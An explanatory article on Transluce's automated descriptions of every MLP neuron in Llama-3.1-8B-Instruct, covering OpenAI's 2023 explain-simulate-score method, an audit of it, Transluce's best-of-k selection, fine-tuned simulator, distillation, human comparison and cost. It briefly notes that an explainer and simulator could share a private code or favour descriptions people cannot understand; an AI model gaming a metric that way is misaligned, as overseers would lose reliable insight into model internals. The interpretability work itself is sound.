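# Transluce's Automatic Descriptions of Every Neuron in Llama-3.1-8B

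## OpenAI's 2023 method and the first audit of it

In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, released a short English description of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions. Transluce later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on some of them so that others could produce more at low cost. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that the descriptions are as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. Their method adapts one that OpenAI published in May 2023.

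### Neurons and descriptions

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by an MLP part, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each token's list separately. An MLP neuron is one unit in the MLP part. It produces one number per token, called its activation, so a text of 64 tokens gives 64 activations per neuron. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI studied, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752.

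Some neurons have an obvious pattern. One in the Llama model, for instance, activates most strongly on text about reinforcement learning. Researchers look for these patterns because a model's outputs may not show how it produced them. OpenAI mentioned biased heuristics and deception as examples of what would be hard to detect from outputs alone. If a bad behaviour depends on particular neurons, an engineer can try to switch them off or edit them, and can use written descriptions to search for them by topic.

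For years people wrote the descriptions by hand. They looked at a neuron's exemplars, the inputs on which its activation is extreme, and noted what these had in common. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, automated this for vision models. (Sarah Schwettmann later co-led the Transluce report.) Most earlier tools chose a label from a fixed list of objects, materials and the like, and could not turn up anything missing from the list. The 2022 method, MILAN, wrote free text. It started from the 15 images that activated a neuron most, with a mask over each to mark where the neuron fired, and searched for the description d with the highest value of

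log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of marked image regions. The first term measures how likely a person is to describe those regions with d, and the second measures how likely a person is to use d for any neuron. Subtracting the second term, with a weight λ of 0.2, favours specific descriptions over generic ones.

MILAN beat the fixed lists. On AlexNet, an image classifier that Hernandez and colleagues had kept out of the training data, its descriptions scored 0.38 for similarity to human ones, against 0.24 for the better of two older tools. But both probabilities came from models trained on human captions, and Hernandez and colleagues had to collect about 60,000 captions, three for each of about 20,000 neurons. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, says this dataset limits MILAN's use on other tasks. GPT-2 XL, already a small model in 2023, would need more than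 900,000 captions at three per neuron.

MILAN also had a problem that more labour would not fix. One neuron in a vision network fired on dog faces and on cupcakes, but its description left out the cupcakes. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over several neurons and each neuron serves several concepts. If so, a short phrase is unlikely to cover everything a neuron does.

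Many researchers therefore describe a different unit, the SAE feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express a model's activations using a larger set of directions, with only a few active at a time. In *understanding and steering llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, the SAE takes the activations x at one layer of a Llama 3 model, computes h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ sets negative values to zero, and reconstructs x as W_dec h + b_dec. Each entry of h is one feature. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept, whereas a neuron stands for several. Transluce described neurons instead, which are already part of the model and need no extra training.

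### Explain, simulate, score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in two separate roles instead of relying on human captions as MILAN did. The subject model, whose neurons they wanted to describe, was GPT-2 XL.

OpenAI first ran tens of thousands of excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the subject model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. Accounts differ on the numbers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, with the five that activated each neuron most going to GPT-4. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) report 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.

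GPT-4 then acted as the explainer. Its prompt listed each token in the exemplars, followed by a tab and the token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt also included a few worked examples from other neurons. From this, GPT-4 wrote a short phrase such as "mentions of pizza and related food items". Bills and colleagues also tried random excerpts, and found that strongly activating ones gave better explanations.

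In the second role, as simulator, GPT-4 received the explanation and some text that the explainer had not been given, without the activations. For each token, it predicted the neuron's activation as a number from 0 to 10. The method averages all eleven numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4 assigns to each, instead of taking the most likely one. If GPT-4 assigns a probability of 50% each to 6 and 8, the prediction is 7.

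The last step compares the predictions with the true activations by computing the Pearson correlation between them over all the tokens of the test texts. This correlation, called the simulation score, is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated. Scale doesn't affect the score, so a simulator that predicted exactly half the true value everywhere would still score 1.

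The choice of test texts matters a great deal because most neurons fire rarely, and a handful of random excerpts may contain no real activation to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. The random excerpts penalize explanations that are too broad, since these lead the simulator to predict activity where the neuron is inactive.

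When a model writes explanations for another copy of itself, a phrase could score well as a private code between the two while meaning little to people. Bills and colleagues checked for this with human raters, who tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores.

They also had a more demanding test, ablation scoring. Correlation only measures whether the explanation predicts the neuron. Ablation scoring measures whether the prediction is good enough to stand in for the neuron inside the model. The experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, lets GPT-2 XL continue, and measures how far its next-token probabilities move from the originals, using a standard distance between probability distributions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). Call that average distance D_sim. Then the experimenter does the same with the neuron fixed at its mean activation and gets D_mean.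 The score is

1 − D_sim / D_mean

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the constant scores 0. Computing this score for hundreds of thousands of neurons takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

### Low scores

OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons and said that the vast majority scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, the figure Choi and colleagues quote beside their own. A correlation of 0.151 means the predictions account for about 2% of the variance in the activations, compared with 64% for a correlation of 0.8. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons scoring at least 0.8 but said that most of these were not very interesting. The team also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain accurately.

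GPT-4's explanations were worse than those human contractors wrote for comparison. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Scores also rose slowly with the size of the explainer model, but they fell steeply with the size of the subject model, which is a bad sign for using the method on frontier systems.

Bills and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on whether the low scores were due to GPT-4 or to the neurons themselves. They started from a random direction in a layer's activations rather than a neuron, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to match the simulated activations better, and repeated. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of the gain may be an artefact, because the procedure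 tunes each direction to the same score used to evaluate it. Still, the gap is very large, which suggests that single neurons were a poor unit to explain.

Part of the trouble was the prompt. Lee and colleagues pointed out that the list of pairs takes up four times as many tokens as the plain text and is hard for a person to follow. They tried showing the excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of its most activating tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 and, with the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, raised the mean score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the format made no significant difference. Another variant they tried, which puts brackets around the activating tokens, is close to what Transluce later used. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing model internals, still offers OpenAI's original prompt on its *oai_token-act-pair* page, with newer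 models such as GPT-4o as explainer.

### The audit

Despite the low average score, a user could keep only the high-scoring explanations, provided a high score means that the explanation is right. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested these high-scoring explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They counted about 1,700 neurons, some 0.6% of the total, with explanations scoring 0.8 or more, and randomly sampled 300 of them.

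Huang and colleagues read each explanation as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on the strings that fit the explanation and on no others. They built one set of sentences to test for false positives and another to test for misses. For false positives, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. For misses, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. A manual check found over 95% of the sentences valid.

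Even with these top-scoring explanations, the neurons fired on only 64% of the strings that fit their explanations (a precision of 0.64), and the explanations covered only half of the neurons' firings (a recall of 0.50). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's explanations did carry information.

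Among these explanations, the simulation score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1). But every explanation in the sample had scored at least 0.8, and a correlation over such a narrow range tends to be weak. The result does not rule out that an explanation scoring 0.8 is usually better than one scoring 0.1. The threshold of zero is also harsh, because a faint activation on an unrelated word counts as a miss just as a strong one does, although GPT-4 had only the strongest activations to work from. A higher threshold might well have raised recall. It could not have raised precision, because it can only turn hits into errors.

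Huang and colleagues have a simple example of how a wrong explanation gets a high score. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" and on nothing else, and the explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both strings, its precision is 0.50. Now take the simulation score. The five top-activating excerpts contain "2000", the simulator predicts high activation there, and the prediction is correct. The mistake about "2001" can lower the score only if "2001" happens to occur in one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of all texts contains it, the chance of that is

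1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so the half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score in 199 cases out of 200. Adding more random texts helps only slowly, since even a hundred of them would include a "2001" less than one time in ten. The audit avoided this problem by drawing its test strings from the explanation itself.

GPT-4 had explained one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when the word "on" came before them, and the days it did not fire on were ones without "on" in front. The explanation described the most common case of some other pattern. Another neuron, supposedly for "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly when Huang and colleagues replaced each adjective with an opposite such as "major", "drastic" or "enormous". They inspected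 100 explanations with misses by hand, and at least six involved antonyms like this. In most of the rest, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to the explanation, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

The wording of the explanations is also ambiguous. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", which has no clear limits. Huang and colleagues doubted that ordinary language is the right medium and suggested something with fixed rules of interpretation, such as a programming language. That would give up much of the convenience of descriptions in words, but their objection is reasonable for model editing, where the exact boundary of a concept matters.

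### Interventions

Even a neuron with an accurate description may play no part in what the model does next. OpenAI had acknowledged that its explanations didn't cover a neuron's effects. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the explanation would be the same in both cases. The second half of the audit examined whether neurons affect what the model does in the way their explanations suggest.

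The technique is to transplant a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Huang and colleagues would run "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and put that value into the run on 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They set up two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions. Together, the concepts covered about 80,000 of the explanations. GPT-2 XL got all the tasks right without intervention.

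A single neuron rarely changes the output, so the auditors intervened on groups. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, took the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. For comparison, they also tested neurons chosen at random and neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones were active on the concept's words and inactive on others.

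On most tasks, the neurons picked by explanation did about as well as random ones, so OpenAI's dataset would have been little help in deciding which neurons to edit. The explanations did better than random selection only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than the direct measurement. This comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the direct measurement used the test inputs. But it does show that the explanations missed relevant neurons. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that ranked highest by direct measurement accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

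Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the predicted way, and they took this as a reason to study groups of neurons. Their evidence comes only from GPT-2 XL, and they warned against applying it directly to other architectures. A year later, Choi and colleagues cited the audit as evidence that automatic descriptions have low precision. They changed the prompt, explainer and simulator in OpenAI's method but kept its correlation score.

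## How Transluce wrote and scored the descriptions

For each neuron, Choi and colleagues sampled many candidate descriptions, gave each a simulation score and kept the best. They also fine-tuned new explainers on the winning descriptions, so that later candidates would be better to begin with. OpenAI had used the simulation score mainly to grade explanations that GPT-4 had already written.

### Exemplars

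A neuron in GPT-2 XL applies one linear function to its input and then a curve that squeezes negative values to almost zero, so only its positive activations can be large. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiplies two functions together:

φ(d) = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here d is the text up to and including the current token, z is the model's list of numbers for that token just before the MLP, and w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's weights. SiLU(x) equals x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to x when x is large and positive, and close to zero when x is large and negative. The first factor, SiLU(w₁ · z), works roughly like a gate, and the second, w₂ · z, can be positive or negative. If w₁ · z is 3, the first factor is about 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 when w₂ · z is 2, and about −5.7 when it is −2.

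A strongly negative activation can therefore carry as much information as a strongly positive one. Choi and colleagues collected two sets of exemplars for each neuron, one for each polarity (the positive or negative side of its activation), and described each set separately. The model has 458,752 neurons, so there are 917,504 descriptions.

A neuron's most positive and most negative activations are often on related topics. For one neuron, the excerpts with the most negative activations are about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Those with the most positive activations include a question about skiing in the eastern Sierra, a list of beers from the east coast, and a timestamp in US Eastern time. A method that looked only at positive activations would have missed the Pacific Northwest excerpts.

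The subject model was trained first on web text and then on chats, so the team searched both kinds of text for exemplars. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots, and 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large set of filtered web pages. Each sequence is at most 95 tokens long. The first 30 are the fixed opening that Llama's chat format places before a user's first message, which leaves 65 for content. The team took the beginnings of conversations and random stretches of web pages, and gave the web text to the subject model as if a user had sent it. Neurons that respond only to something late in a long conversation would be hard to describe from this material.

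Transluce divided the sequences into three same-sized splits, each with equal numbers of chats and web excerpts. The team took the explainer's exemplars from the training split and scored candidate descriptions on texts from the validation split. It kept the test split mainly for the comparison with a human expert.

To find a neuron's exemplars, a program ranks sequences by the neuron's highest activation on any token. The example command in *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, Transluce's guide to the released code, searches a million sequences and keeps the top 100, or 0.01%. Doing this for every neuron takes about 64 hours on two A100 GPUs, and the stored exemplars fill 427 GB. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that behaviours they wanted to study sometimes depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions might not cover.

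### The prompt and the candidates

OpenAI's prompt listed every token with a number beside it. Transluce left the text intact and put double braces around the strongly activating tokens, as in "Submissions are {{due September}} {{1}}st". It also adjusted the threshold for highlighting so that each prompt had at least three marked tokens. This format is simpler, but the explainer cannot distinguish the strongest activation from one half as strong. Lee and colleagues had already tried almost the same format with square brackets. Their bracketed prompt averaged 886 tokens, the shortest of the formats they tested, and with GPT-3.5 as the explainer it raised the mean score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.113.

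In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) print the instructions they used with Transluce's Llama explainer. Llama processes text from left to right, so the instructions include a warning that a neuron's activation can depend only on earlier words and that the description should not rely on later ones.

Braces mark where a neuron fires, but the words that made it fire may come earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's firing only in the first three layers. The explainer has to infer which earlier words matter by comparing excerpts. It also isn't shown how the neuron affects the model's output. By contrast, the default prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) pairs marked excerpts with a list of output tokens that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

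Each of Transluce's prompts contained 10 to 20 exemplars and one worked example taken from OpenAI's 19 "neuron puzzles", which are artificial activation patterns with known correct descriptions. The team varied the exemplars and the worked example between samples so that the candidate descriptions would differ.

How much they can differ is clear from neuron 8,883 in the last layer, which Transluce labels L31/N8883. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders, a Russian text about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about dark matter. The topics are unrelated, but the excerpts contain "ABLE", "наборов", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito", all of which have the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent. From the neuron's positive exemplars, the explainer wrote these five candidates:

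| Simulation score | Candidate description |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" |
| 0.28 | tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially "A", "B" |
| 0.08 | mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something |
| 0.04 | activation on "specific delimited terms", mostly technical words or ones tied to their context |
| 0.01 | specific terms related to technical information or official documentation |

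Only one candidate identifies the pattern. The candidate that scored 0.08 wrongly treats a fragment of "stable" as the idea of stability. The one that scored 0.04 refers to "delimited terms", apparently meaning the braces, which exist only in the prompt. An explainer with only one attempt could easily have produced either of these.

Best-of-k means sampling k candidate descriptions and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) call the ordinary method of describing top exemplars MaxAct, and they call Transluce's version, which adds best-of-k selection, MaxAct++.

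Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object in *NeuronScope* that best-of-k has no feedback loop. The explainer writes each candidate without access to the others' scores, so it cannot use them to correct a description that is nearly right. Their method gives the scores to a model that revises the description over several rounds. They concede that the extra computation may make the method impractical for describing every neuron in a model, which was Transluce's goal.

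### The simulation score

To score a candidate, Choi and colleagues used 25 texts from the validation split: the 20 on which the neuron's activation was most extreme, and five random ones. OpenAI had used five of each. The tokens of all 25 texts go into a single list, and the score is the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the true activations over that list:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[ Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)² ]

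Here aₜ is the true activation at token t, pₜ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over the whole list.

The Llama tokenizer splits the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st" into eight tokens. The first row below shows invented activations for a hypothetical neuron that responds to deadlines. The other rows show the predictions a simulator might make from three different descriptions.

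| | Sub | missions | are | due | September | (space) | 1 | st | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | |
| "due dates" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| "dates" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| "the word *due*" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

With "due dates", every prediction is 80% of the true value, so the score is a perfect 1.

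The description "dates" scores 0, even though it sounds close. The simulator predicts 10 on the last four tokens and 0 on the first four, but the true activations average 2.5 in both halves. The predictions therefore contain no information about where the neuron is more active, and the products in the formula's numerator add up to zero.

The last description, "the word *due*", leaves out the date but still scores 75 / √(100 × 87.5), or 0.80, because it predicts the largest activation correctly. An incomplete description can therefore score fairly high.

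Random texts can lower such a score. Suppose one of them is "The bus is late due to heavy rain", which also has eight tokens, and the neuron stays at zero throughout. Given the description "the word *due*", the simulator wrongly predicts 10 at "due". The score drops to 75 / √(125 × 175), or 0.51, over the combined 16 tokens. The description "due dates" keeps its score of 1 if the simulator predicts zero throughout the second sentence.

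The score drops only because tokens from different texts are pooled. Within the bus sentence alone, the true activation is constant, so the correlation is undefined. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead compute a correlation within each text and average the results, so their scores are not directly comparable with Transluce's.

Transluce's score still relies on only five random texts to catch descriptions that are too broad, so it has the same weakness that the 2023 audit illustrated with the example "year 2000 and 2001".

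### A smaller simulator

Best-of-k multiplies the amount of scoring. With 25 candidates for each of the 917,504 descriptions and 25 texts per candidate, the simulator has to process more than 570 million texts.

OpenAI's approach of prompting a general model was too slow for scoring descriptions of every neuron. A model needs to be large to simulate a neuron from instructions alone, and the prompt is long because each token comes with a tab and a placeholder for the predicted number. OpenAI had found a way to get all the predictions for a text in one pass through the model, but Choi and colleagues judged that even this needed too much computation. The one-pass method also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the numbers 0 to 10, which most companies do not provide for their proprietary models.

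They instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for this one task. The input is a description followed by a text, without instructions or worked examples. At each token of the text, the model was trained to predict the neuron's true activation, scaled and rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, rather than the next token. The training loss excluded positions in the description. The resulting simulator needs only one pass over a short input.

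The training data posed a circular problem. A simulator should learn from accurate descriptions paired with true activations, but the team needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate. Writing enough of them by hand would have been expensive. So they trained in two stages:

1. For the first simulator, they took 2,109 neurons and paired each scoring text with a random candidate description, good or bad. With two polarities and 25 texts for each, this gave 105,450 training examples.
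2. They then drew a new sample of 2,000 neurons and used the first simulator to pick the best candidate for each polarity. A second simulator learned from these descriptions, each paired with five of the neuron's 25 scoring texts, or about 20,000 examples in all.

Bad descriptions in the first stage may have trained the simulator to guess activations from the text and give the description too little weight. The second stage uses better training data, but it cannot remove every error of the first simulator, because that simulator chose the descriptions. Training also rewards a simulator for matching the neuron's activations even if it doesn't interpret descriptions as a person would. Choi and colleagues warned that it could learn links between descriptions and activations that people would not recognize, and could then favour descriptions that are harder to understand.

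Some neurons respond to special tokens, which Llama's chat format uses to mark things like the start of a text and the end of a speaker's turn. A description of such a neuron may have to name the token. At first the simulator could not score these descriptions, because it used the same tokenizer as the subject model, which converts a special token's written name into the token itself. The team added four new tokens to the simulator's vocabulary as substitutes. They also made sure that the first training set included 109 neurons with at least one candidate description that mentioned a special token.

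### Distillation

Sampling 50 candidates to get one good description is wasteful if a model can learn to write the good one sooner. Distillation means fine-tuning a model on the selected outputs of another model or of a costlier procedure. Choi and colleagues did this twice, and three explainers were involved:

| Explainer | Learned from | Wrote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI's own training only | 50 candidates for each polarity of 2,000 neurons |
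| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | the best of each 50 | 25 candidates for each polarity of every neuron; the best of each 25 form the database |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | database descriptions of 8,000 neurons | none of the database |

The training examples for the fine-tuned models had the same format as before, with 10 to 20 exemplars in double braces, but no worked example. Transluce fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with one pass over its roughly 4,000 examples. It then gave the fine-tuned model exemplars from the training split for every neuron and used the second simulator to choose among the model's candidate descriptions.

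Transluce developed the Llama explainer last, and it slightly outscored the model it had learned from. Transluce nevertheless used GPT-4o-mini for the full run because it was faster. The number of available GPUs limited the Llama model's speed, while GPT-4o-mini ran on OpenAI's servers and its speed depended only on how many requests the team could send.

Through distillation, the model also learns to write the kind of descriptions that the simulation score rewards. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) blame this score for descriptions whose neurons often also fire on unrelated text.

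### Code and weights

The code repository, Transluce's *observatory* (2024), went online on 31 October 2024, eight days after the report. The weights of the explainer, Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer*, and of the simulator, Transluce's *llama_8b_simulator*, are free to download. The code and both models have the permissive MIT licence. With them and the stored exemplars, a researcher can generate and score new descriptions of Llama neurons without OpenAI's API. Transluce generated the descriptions in its database with a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which is proprietary.

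The method is harder to apply to other models. The code requires the subject model and the simulator to share a tokenizer, because both must produce activations for the same tokens. The guide listed code for fine-tuning new simulators as forthcoming but did not include it. When Arora and colleagues studied Qwen3 32B, which has a different tokenizer, no fine-tuned explainer or simulator existed for it, so they prompted Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

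SAE features need less adaptation if they come from a Llama model. According to Transluce, a user has to add a function that computes the feature's activations and change how the code numbers its units. Li and colleagues trained a new simulator using the same method, with Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features and exemplars from FineWeb.

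## What Transluce measured and what the comparison with a human shows

Transluce's descriptions scored slightly higher than a human expert's, whereas GPT-4's explanations in Bills and colleagues' 2023 study were worse than those of human contractors.

### The human comparison

Choi and colleagues first had four experts describe several random neurons. The expert who consistently scored highest, an author of the report, then built the full comparison set of 100 neurons, drawn at random from all layers, with one randomly chosen polarity for each. The expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer but not its descriptions, and could run the simulator on the validation texts, check the score and try again. The work took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron, and produced 3.01 descriptions per neuron on average, while the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25.

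For each side, the team kept the description with the best validation score and scored it again on the test split with two simulators. One was their own fine-tuned model. The other was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model not fine-tuned for the task, which they prompted using OpenAI's method.

| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where automated scored higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
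| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 | 0.000000004 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two sides were equally good on average.

A gap of this size can make little difference to a reader. For the neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, both descriptions name the topic and then list some typical words. The automated one scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74, a larger difference than the average gap, yet a person would learn the same thing from either.

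The explainer also had more attempts to find a good description, 25 to the expert's three or so. Unlike the explainer, the expert could learn from each score before writing the next description, so three human attempts are worth more than three random samples. But nobody knows how the expert would have done with 25 attempts.

A more serious problem is that the fine-tuned simulator scored descriptions it had helped to select. It was trained on descriptions by GPT-4o-mini, so it was fitted to that model's phrasing. It was then used to select the descriptions for fine-tuning the explainer, to choose the best of the explainer's 25 attempts, and to score the chosen one. An explainer trained on descriptions that this simulator selected should score well when the same simulator is used to evaluate it.

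Results from the prompted 70B model partly address this objection. That model had no training on neuron descriptions, yet the automated descriptions still scored higher on average when it was the simulator. Their lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but all the scores were lower, and the lead remained 11 or 12% of the human score. Familiar phrasing therefore can't fully explain the lead. However, the explainer was still trained using the first simulator's scores. Some habits which that training encouraged, such as listing example words, might help any language model predict activations without making a description clearer to people.

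Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Ratings by people would have checked it directly, but Transluce reports none. It does report that, with both simulators, the human and automated scores tend to be high or low on the same neurons. The simulators and the expert apparently agree about which neurons are hard to describe. Choi and colleagues call this a good sign but not proof that the simulator's preferences match people's.

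These results suggest that Transluce's descriptions score about as well as human ones on automated metrics. The report also says that its descriptions "out-perform" human ones, but that claim is too strong because the comparison relied on one human expert and a metric that the explainer was trained to maximize.

*ADAG* later used the released Llama explainer and simulator to compare automated descriptions with an expert's. Arora and colleagues had the expert and the explainer describe the same eight groups of neurons, and kept the best of the explainer's 20 descriptions for each group. The expert averaged 0.779 and the explainer 0.774, and each scored higher on four groups. Eight groups are too few to detect a small difference, and the scores again came from the fine-tuned simulator.

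### Missing and misleading baselines

Transluce did not compare its explainers with a frontier model such as the full-sized GPT-4o. Puri and colleagues later found that stronger explainers write better descriptions, so a frontier model might well have done better with the same number of samples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares trained explainers with descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but for SAE features, so the comparison is still missing for neurons.

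OpenAI's average of 0.151 and Transluce's 0.61 come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. The tests used different subject models and different scoring texts, with a larger share of top-activating texts in Transluce's. They also used different simulators, which can affect scores considerably. In Transluce's own results, the same 100 neurons scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other. Transluce also kept the best of 25 descriptions.

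Better descriptions cannot explain the whole gap, because the scores were still above 0.151 when Transluce used an ordinary GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's prompt format, which puts a number beside every token. Choi and colleagues suggest differences in the subject model and the source of the exemplars as possible reasons.

The distribution of scores also differs from OpenAI's. In GPT-2 XL, the most common scores in most layers were near zero, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, scores generally fell with depth. In the Llama model, the most common scores in each layer are close to or above 0.5, and the average falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises. The untuned GPT-4o-mini and the Llama explainer produce the same pattern on a sample of 2,000 neurons, so the pattern probably comes from the neurons or the scoring rather than from one particular explainer.

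In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores cluster around two values, one low and one high. Few neurons in these layers score near their layer's average, so the score of an individual description is a better guide to its quality.

### Scores on the validation texts

Apart from the human comparison, all of Transluce's results use the validation split, which Transluce also used to choose which description to keep. This inflates the scores a little. If two descriptions are equally good in general but one happens to suit the 25 validation texts better, best-of-25 selection will keep that one, and its score will be partly due to luck.

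The team measured the effect on 100 random neurons. Scores on the validation and test splits were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average, with the test scores often slightly lower. This difference is small relative to a score of 0.61, but it is as large as the gap between human and machine with the prompted simulator. The human comparison therefore needed the test split, because the side with 25 attempts had more chances to score well by luck than the side with three.

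Choi and colleagues say they didn't score the whole database on the test split because of the cost. Scoring it would have taken 116 GPU hours. At the roughly $1.79 per GPU hour they paid for simulation, that is about $210, or 1% of what they spent on the database.

### More samples, fine-tuning and prompts

The best of several descriptions scores higher than a single one, and Transluce measured by how much. For 2,000 random neurons, the team plotted the average score of the best description against k, the number of samples from the untuned GPT-4o-mini. The curve closely followed a power law that levels off at a ceiling, which one can write as

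s(k) = c − a × k^(−b)

Here s(k) is the average best score, c is the ceiling, and a and b are positive constants that set how far below the ceiling the curve starts and how fast it approaches. If b were 0.5, the distance to the ceiling would halve at four samples and again at 16. Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to k up to 25, and it correctly predicted the scores for k from 26 to 50. A team can therefore estimate from a small trial how much the score would rise with more samples. The law applies to the simulation score, though, and more samples also mean more chances to find a phrase that the simulator overrates.

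Fine-tuning raises scores at every number of samples. Fifty samples from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini score as well as about 150 from the original. Fine-tuning also raises the fitted ceiling, so the original model could not fully catch up by sampling more. The Llama explainer's further gain is much smaller. None of the neurons in this test were used to train the explainers.

The team also tried three changes to the prompt, using the untuned GPT-4o-mini, and all of them lowered the scores:

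- **Numbers instead of braces.** OpenAI's list of tokens and activations did worse than text with the active tokens marked. Together with Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this suggests that a clear layout matters most for weaker explainers.
- **More worked examples.** One example was better than several at every k. Choi and colleagues suggest that extra examples make the descriptions too similar to each other, but they point out that this can't explain the result at k = 1, where there is only one description to choose.
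- **Chain of thought.** Asking the model to reason in explicit steps before answering also hurt. They again suspect a loss of variety.

These tests have the same weakness as the main human comparison, because the fine-tuned simulator was trained on descriptions written with the prompt that scored best. For the format test, the team repeated the scoring on 100 neurons with the prompted 70B model, and the format with braces again scored best. The other two results were scored only with the fine-tuned simulator. They also come from a small 2024 model, and a current reasoning model might well benefit from thinking before it answers.

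### Cost

Transluce paid OpenAI $15,951 to generate the descriptions and spent another $5,174 on 2,891 GPU hours of simulation. The total of $21,125 comes to $0.046 for each of the 458,752 neurons, or about $0.023 per polarity.

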